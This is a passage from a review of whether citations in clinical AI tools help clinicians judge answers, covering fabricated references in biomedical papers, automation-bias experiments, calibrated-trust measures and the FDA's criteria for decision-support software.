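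Qi and Pan argue from these results that a language model on its own lacks three things that evidence-based medicine depends on: contact with the patients behind the numbers, participation in the shared procedures experts use to appraise evidence, and accountability for its recommendations. The last point holds however accurate models become, because someone has to be responsible for a prescription. The first is less convincing, because guideline panels also work mostly from published reports, and the main example, in which DeepSeek confused two subgroups whose results were 0.78 and 0.79, looks like an ordinary copying error. The experiment was small, covered two topics and tested models without the tools that clinical systems use. Qi and Pan themselves recommend connecting models to verified data, fixed review procedures and expert oversight.

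### Invented references in published papers

Retrieval systems rarely invent sources, but the papers they retrieve may cite invented ones. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) audited nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They compared each of the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number with the record for that number. Software and a language model filtered out formatting errors such as shortened titles. The researchers then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it.

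An audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 flagged references and confirmed that 91% were fabricated. The audit did not measure how many fabricated references it missed. It also excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number, and an invented reference may well lack one. The increase is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools, but the researchers also name paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes.

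Only about one in 24,000 of the checked references was fabricated, so the direct danger to a clinician is still small. The danger is greater when a paper bases its conclusions on invented studies. According to *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), a notice in the journal Cureus, 25 of the 35 studies in a systematic review of small language models in health care matched no identifiable publication. The review's tables had labelled them "[Placeholder]". Before the retraction, a system that cited this review for its conclusions could have passed checks for both existence and support, because the review was real and stated those conclusions.

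### Curated collections, grades and dates

Developers can prevent some of these failures. A hospital can limit its collection to current guidelines, and software can check every reference against a retraction database before displaying it. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend such automatic checks.

The evidence on curated collections is mixed. The three research tools that performed worst in the retraction test search scholarly literature, and Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that their databases are not updated often enough. They analysed OpenEvidence separately and found that it did well on topic overviews. But in an earlier version of the paper, they reported that it answered all five questions correctly for only 2 of 13 papers. Excluding retracted papers from a collection may keep them out of overviews but also leave the system without the information it needs to alert a clinician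 that a particular paper was retracted. Keeping retraction notices in the collection would address this.

Peng and Feng propose showing the study design, date, population, guideline status and any retraction beside each citation. They suggest an experiment that varies each feature separately and measures whether readers distinguish strong evidence from weak. They present the benefits as hypotheses, and no published study seems to have tested such a display with clinicians. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade already shows the strength of the evidence. Alibaba trained Quark with authority labels and showed that a model can learn to cite approved sources more often, but an approved source is not necessarily the right one for a patient.

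Labels would help most with weak study designs, old documents and retractions, because these are properties of the source. They would help less with the 68-year-old whose blood pressure is 136/84, since the ACC/AHA and the AAFP each give the top grade to their own target. For that patient, a system would have to search deliberately for guidelines that disagree, then report both targets and the patients and trials each is based on. It should also ask how the clinic measured the blood pressure.

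## Do citations help clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones?

The clinician who asked the question is usually the last person who can catch a cited answer that is unsupported, out of date or about the wrong kind of patient. Premise 5 was that clinicians can and do check. Experiments have shown that citations raise people's trust in an answer, and that wrong advice from a computer makes doctors more likely to make wrong decisions. None of the experiments described here tested whether citations help doctors resist such advice.

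### How to measure calibrated trust

To measure calibrated trust, researchers need to know whether each answer was right and whether the clinician accepted it. Suppose a system without citations answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and clinicians respond like this (all the numbers are invented):

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 15 |

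The clinicians responded appropriately 75 times, accepting 60 right answers and rejecting 15 wrong ones. Accepting the other 5 wrong answers was over-reliance, and rejecting the other 20 right answers was under-reliance.

Now suppose the developer adds citations. They might simply reassure clinicians, or they might help them find the errors:

| Version | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Appropriate responses |
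|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 60 of 80 (75%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 65 | 75 |
| Citations that reassure | 68 of 80 (85%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 81 | 75 |
| Citations that inform | 72 of 80 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 74 | 90 |

With the reassuring citations, clinicians accept 16 more answers, so this version would rank first in a survey of acceptance. But they respond appropriately no more often, because eight of the extra answers they accept are right and eight are wrong. Patients are probably worse off, since acting on a wrong dose usually does more harm than needlessly looking up a right one.

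The number of appropriate responses can mislead too. A clinician who accepted everything would score 80, which is better than the first two versions, simply because the system is usually right. A measure that gives no credit for blind acceptance is

discrimination = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

This is zero for someone who accepts everything. It is 50 percentage points without citations, 20 with the reassuring citations and 80 with the informative ones.

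Few researchers collect the data for such a calculation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of health professionals working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 asked people to report it and 17 observed behaviour, such as overriding the AI. Only 6 measured calibration, for example by comparing people's trust with how often the AI was right. Strong and colleagues warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence that people rely on AI appropriately.

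Their review also covers 53 studies of explanations and displays of uncertainty, which, like citations, are meant to help clinicians judge an answer. In 38 of them, these features made the AI easier to interpret and improved accuracy. In 22, some formats took more mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much (a study could report both benefits and drawbacks). In one experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations, explanations helped clinicians accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. Extra information can therefore help clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones, but it does not always do so.

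*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests why an explanation can be persuasive without helping anyone spot a mistake. Software often produces the explanation after the prediction, as an approximation of how the model reached it. A citation added after the answer has a similar weakness, but the reader can at least compare the statement with a real document. For this reason, Sánchez counts retrieval from identified sources among the more concrete safeguards.

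### Random citations raised trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on citations and trust, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person typed in ten questions of their choice, read ChatGPT's answers, which were cut to at most three sentences, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10.

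The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Their software found the citations by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer. Some participants saw citations to these pages, while others saw citations to pages found for other people's questions. The citations appeared as numbers in brackets, and hovering over one showed the web address.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, which suggests that they were responding more to the presence of a source than to the amount of evidence.

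Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%), and more than half of participants never checked any. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation, which showed its address, so the share who read a source must have been lower. Those who checked gave lower trust ratings. This correlation could mean that seeing the addresses reduced trust, or that people who already doubted an answer were more likely to look. When participants had checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. A glance at the address may be enough to show that a source is completely unrelated.

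How much citations help depends on how often clinicians check them. Suppose again that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that a careful check finds full support for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. A clinician who checked every answer and accepted only the supported ones would accept 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones. A clinician who checked a random tenth and accepted the rest without checking would accept, on average, about 79 right answers and 19 wrong ones, which is hardly better than the 80 right and 20 wrong accepted with no checking at all.

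People who check the answers that seem odd, rather than choosing at random, could catch a good share of the errors with a few checks. But nothing prompts them to check an error that looks plausible, like the altered olanzapine dose of 45 mg that GPT-4o accepted in the ClashEval test.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to clinicians. The participants were members of the public who could ask about anything they liked and had no patient to treat or decision to make. Doctors learn to appraise evidence, already know many of the answers, and are responsible for what they prescribe, so they might check citations more often and be harder to impress. But they have less time, and a misplaced citation in a medical tool would probably be to another medical paper, which is harder to spot than a web page on an unrelated subject. Ding and colleagues also did not record whether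 the answers were right, so their experiment shows an effect on trust but cannot show whether participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones.

### Physicians were as satisfied with invented references

Evidence from doctors is scarcer. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) studied five physicians with no formal training in using language models, all at one Israeli hospital. The physicians put 25 treatment questions from their own practice to GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and OpenEvidence, then rated the answers. In a second round, they rated answers to 25 new questions without knowing whether each answer came from a model or a human researcher. Researchers separately checked whether each cited source existed, whether its details were correct and whether it was relevant.

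The physicians' satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the citations. About 65% of o1's references did not exist, but this did not lower its ratings, and OpenEvidence, whose references were all real, was rated no higher. The human researchers' references were also all real. In the second round, the physicians found the researchers' answers somewhat clearer and more reliable than the models', but overall satisfaction did not differ significantly.

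Ben Shitrit and colleagues suggest automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it, as one explanation. Their data cannot establish this. They did not assess whether the advice was correct, and an answer with invented references can still contain good advice. The physicians also rated the answers without acting on them, because the hospital's ethics board did not allow the responses to guide care. With only five physicians, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of citation quality. But if these physicians had routinely looked up the references, finding two out of three sources missing would probably have changed their ratings. Hospitals should therefore not treat user satisfaction as evidence that a tool's sources are sound.

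### When the computer is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in medical imaging. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. They believed a new AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

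| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect is probably a different size in practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The study also compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread without any suggestion.

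A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Clinicians may therefore be most vulnerable to AI errors outside their own field, where many of the questions in the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence arose.

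AI can mislead doctors by what it leaves out as well as by what it shows. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers chose a set with unusually many AI errors, so the size of this drop is uncertain.

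Training does not remove the problem. Sánchez also reports a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them could consult a language model whose advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that physicians find it hard to judge advice under uncertainty, regardless of its source.

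In a news item from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. Citations could help teach users how the system reasons by showing what its advice is based on. But a clinician may have to read a paper to check a cited treatment recommendation, whereas a radiologist can check an AI's mark on an image in seconds by looking at the same area again.

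### Doctors agreed more with right and wrong suggestions alike

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a tool much closer to the systems in this report. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 voice consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with a language model playing the patients. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the doctors saw possible diagnoses with brief reasons from an assistant that retrieved text from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. In the other 120, they had no diagnostic aids.

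After each consultation, the doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. These included the correct one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The accuracy of the doctor's first diagnosis rose from 47.8% to 57.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The assistant also ran in the background when its suggestions were hidden, which shows how often doctors reached the same diagnosis, right or wrong, on their own. Some studies of automation bias don't include this comparison in their scoring. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, for example, counted a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

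The published counts from the Madrid trial give a real version of the table above. "Agreed" means that the doctor's first diagnosis matched a leading suggestion from the assistant:

| Assistant's suggestions | Agreed when the suggestion was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 24 points |
| Shown | 73 of 89 (82%) | 29 of 51 (57%) | 25 points |

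Seeing the assistant's suggestions raised doctors' agreement with them by about 18 points when the suggestions were right and 16 points when they were wrong. The doctors' ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones hardly changed, so they probably gained from the assistant only because its suggestions were right more often than wrong, in 162 of the 260 consultations.

These numbers are small. After adjustment, doctors agreed with wrong suggestions 55.8% of the time when they saw them and 38.8% when they did not. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), with a plausible range from 3 points lower to 37 points higher. In an exploratory analysis, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest quarter. This fits the earlier calculation of when retrieval helps and when it harms.

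The doctors rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 4.46 out of 5, even though they agreed with it more than half the time when it was wrong. This is another reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of safety. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, but they published their data, and the three doctors who judged the diagnoses did not know which consultations had used it. The trial compared consultations with and without the assistant, so it cannot show what the assistant's guideline sources contributed.

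### Good advice that doctors left out

Doctors also lose useful advice when they ignore right answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect patients. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm. A plan could score badly for including a harmful action or for leaving out a necessary one.

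An updated version of the paper, with results from 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical retrieval tools. Depending on the system, following its advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates, but as with other comparisons of whole products, retrieval may not be the reason.

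In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the next dose, contact her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer, which Wu and colleagues present as weaker, was to continue with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. A cited protocol for slow infusions could support every step of Gemini's plan without showing that this patient's reaction had been too severe for that plan.

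More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Citations do little to help with these, because a clinician could check every sentence against its source and still not learn that the answer had left out an essential test.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 101 US physicians in internal, family, emergency and general medicine each wrote management plans for six cases. For two cases, they could use the internet and medical references but no AI; for two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4; and for the last two, they could use any resources, including commercial clinical AI tools. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

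The gains were modest, and the assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often gave appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice.

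This looks like under-reliance, but physicians who leave out a recommendation have not always rejected it. They may think some routine advice is too obvious to state, and the automated grader often counted implied actions as missing. Physicians who chose to use AI did much better than those who did not, but this comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the cases they had.

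The trial did not evaluate citations, so they might still help by persuading physicians to adopt good recommendations they would otherwise leave out. In the invented example, even the reassuring citations led clinicians to accept eight more right answers, along with eight more wrong ones. Whether the benefit is worth the additional errors depends on what those errors are.

The same profession, and probably the same person, can both over-rely and under-rely on suggestions. A doctor may follow a wrong suggestion on an unfamiliar problem and ignore a right one on a familiar problem. A feature that raises or lowers trust in all suggestions would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other.

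### How often do clinicians open the sources?

None of these studies of clinicians recorded how often participants opened a cited source or how long they took to check one, and none varied the citations while keeping the answers the same, as Ding and colleagues did with members of the public. The *JAMA* figures on OpenEvidence count queries and don't show whether anyone read the references.

Clinicians cannot realistically check every reference. Lotan and colleagues found an average of 33 references per OpenEvidence answer. Checking them at 30 seconds each would take more than 16 minutes, while the assisted consultations in the Madrid trial lasted about six minutes on average. Word-for-word quotations beside each claim would make checking faster, but clinicians would still need to choose which claims to check.

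A fairly simple trial could answer the main question. Researchers would give clinicians a mixture of right and wrong answers to realistic questions and randomly vary what appears beside each answer: nothing, a link, a supporting quotation, or a genuine citation that does not support the claim. The software would record which sources each clinician opened, for how long, and what the clinician then decided. The wrong answers should include plausible errors, such as the atrial fibrillation dose of apixaban for a patient with a leg clot, because clinicians could easily reject an absurd dose without a source. If citations work as their proponents hope, clinicians who see supporting quotations should accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and those who see unsupportive citations should become more suspicious.

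The researchers would also need to measure confidence separately from decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes kept the same rating after seeing the AI's output but became more or less confident in it. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A citation could likewise leave a doctor's decision unchanged but make the doctor less likely to reconsider it later.

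### The US legal test

In the United States, whether a clinician can check the basis of a recommendation affects how the government regulates the software. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which brings it under the FDA's oversight. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
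2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It is guidance and not law, so developers can use another approach that satisfies the statute. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends giving the professional several kinds of information, some of which can go in the product's labelling instead of beside each answer. Here is how they might apply to the apixaban example:

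| Recommended information | For the 82-year-old patient | Would a list of citations provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Drug dosing for adults, for use by prescribers | No |
| Patient information used, and anything missing | Age 82, weight 58 kg, no creatinine result | No |
| How the software works, the data behind it and how well it performed in tests | A plain description of the search and the model, with test results | No |
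| Sources, identified and available to the user | The April 2025 label, section 2.1 | Yes, if the clinician can open them |
| How the logic applies to this patient | Two of the three characteristics are present, so the dose is 2.5 mg | No |

A list of citations alone would therefore fall well short of what the FDA recommends. The row on how the logic applies may matter most to a clinician, because there they could see that an answer had used the atrial fibrillation rule for a leg clot.

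Two of the FDA's examples show why access to the sources matters. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It meets the fourth criterion because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, shows which ones best match the patient and includes the warnings from the drug labels. Another program ranks depression treatments in a similar way but does not make the full reports available, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings, so the FDA would regulate it as a device. By the same reasoning, a link to an abstract may not be enough if the clinician cannot get past the journal's paywall. Adding more links would not solve the problem, because the agency also advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant details first.

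A system that gives one dose instead of a list of options may not meet the third criterion, because the FDA does not regard a specific treatment directive as a recommendation. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples of software that can be exempt include software that gives drug recommendations consistent with the current label. The apixaban answer would probably fit this example if the system used the current label and showed how it applied to the patient.

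Software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, however good its citations are, because of the risk of automation bias. The FDA defines this bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act because no prompt appeared. It considers the bias stronger when someone has to act quickly, because there is too little time to weigh other information. A tool that answers routine questions about apixaban doses could therefore be exempt. One intended to guide reversal of the drug in a patient who is bleeding heavily could still be sold, but the FDA would oversee it as a device.

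The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and the guidance doesn't set a minimum for how often they must open the sources or catch mistakes. A tool could meet the criterion even if most users accepted every answer without checking it. The FDA does say that some developers may need usability testing to determine whether their design meets the criterion. Developers could include wrong answers in those tests and count how many clinicians accept with and without the sources displayed.
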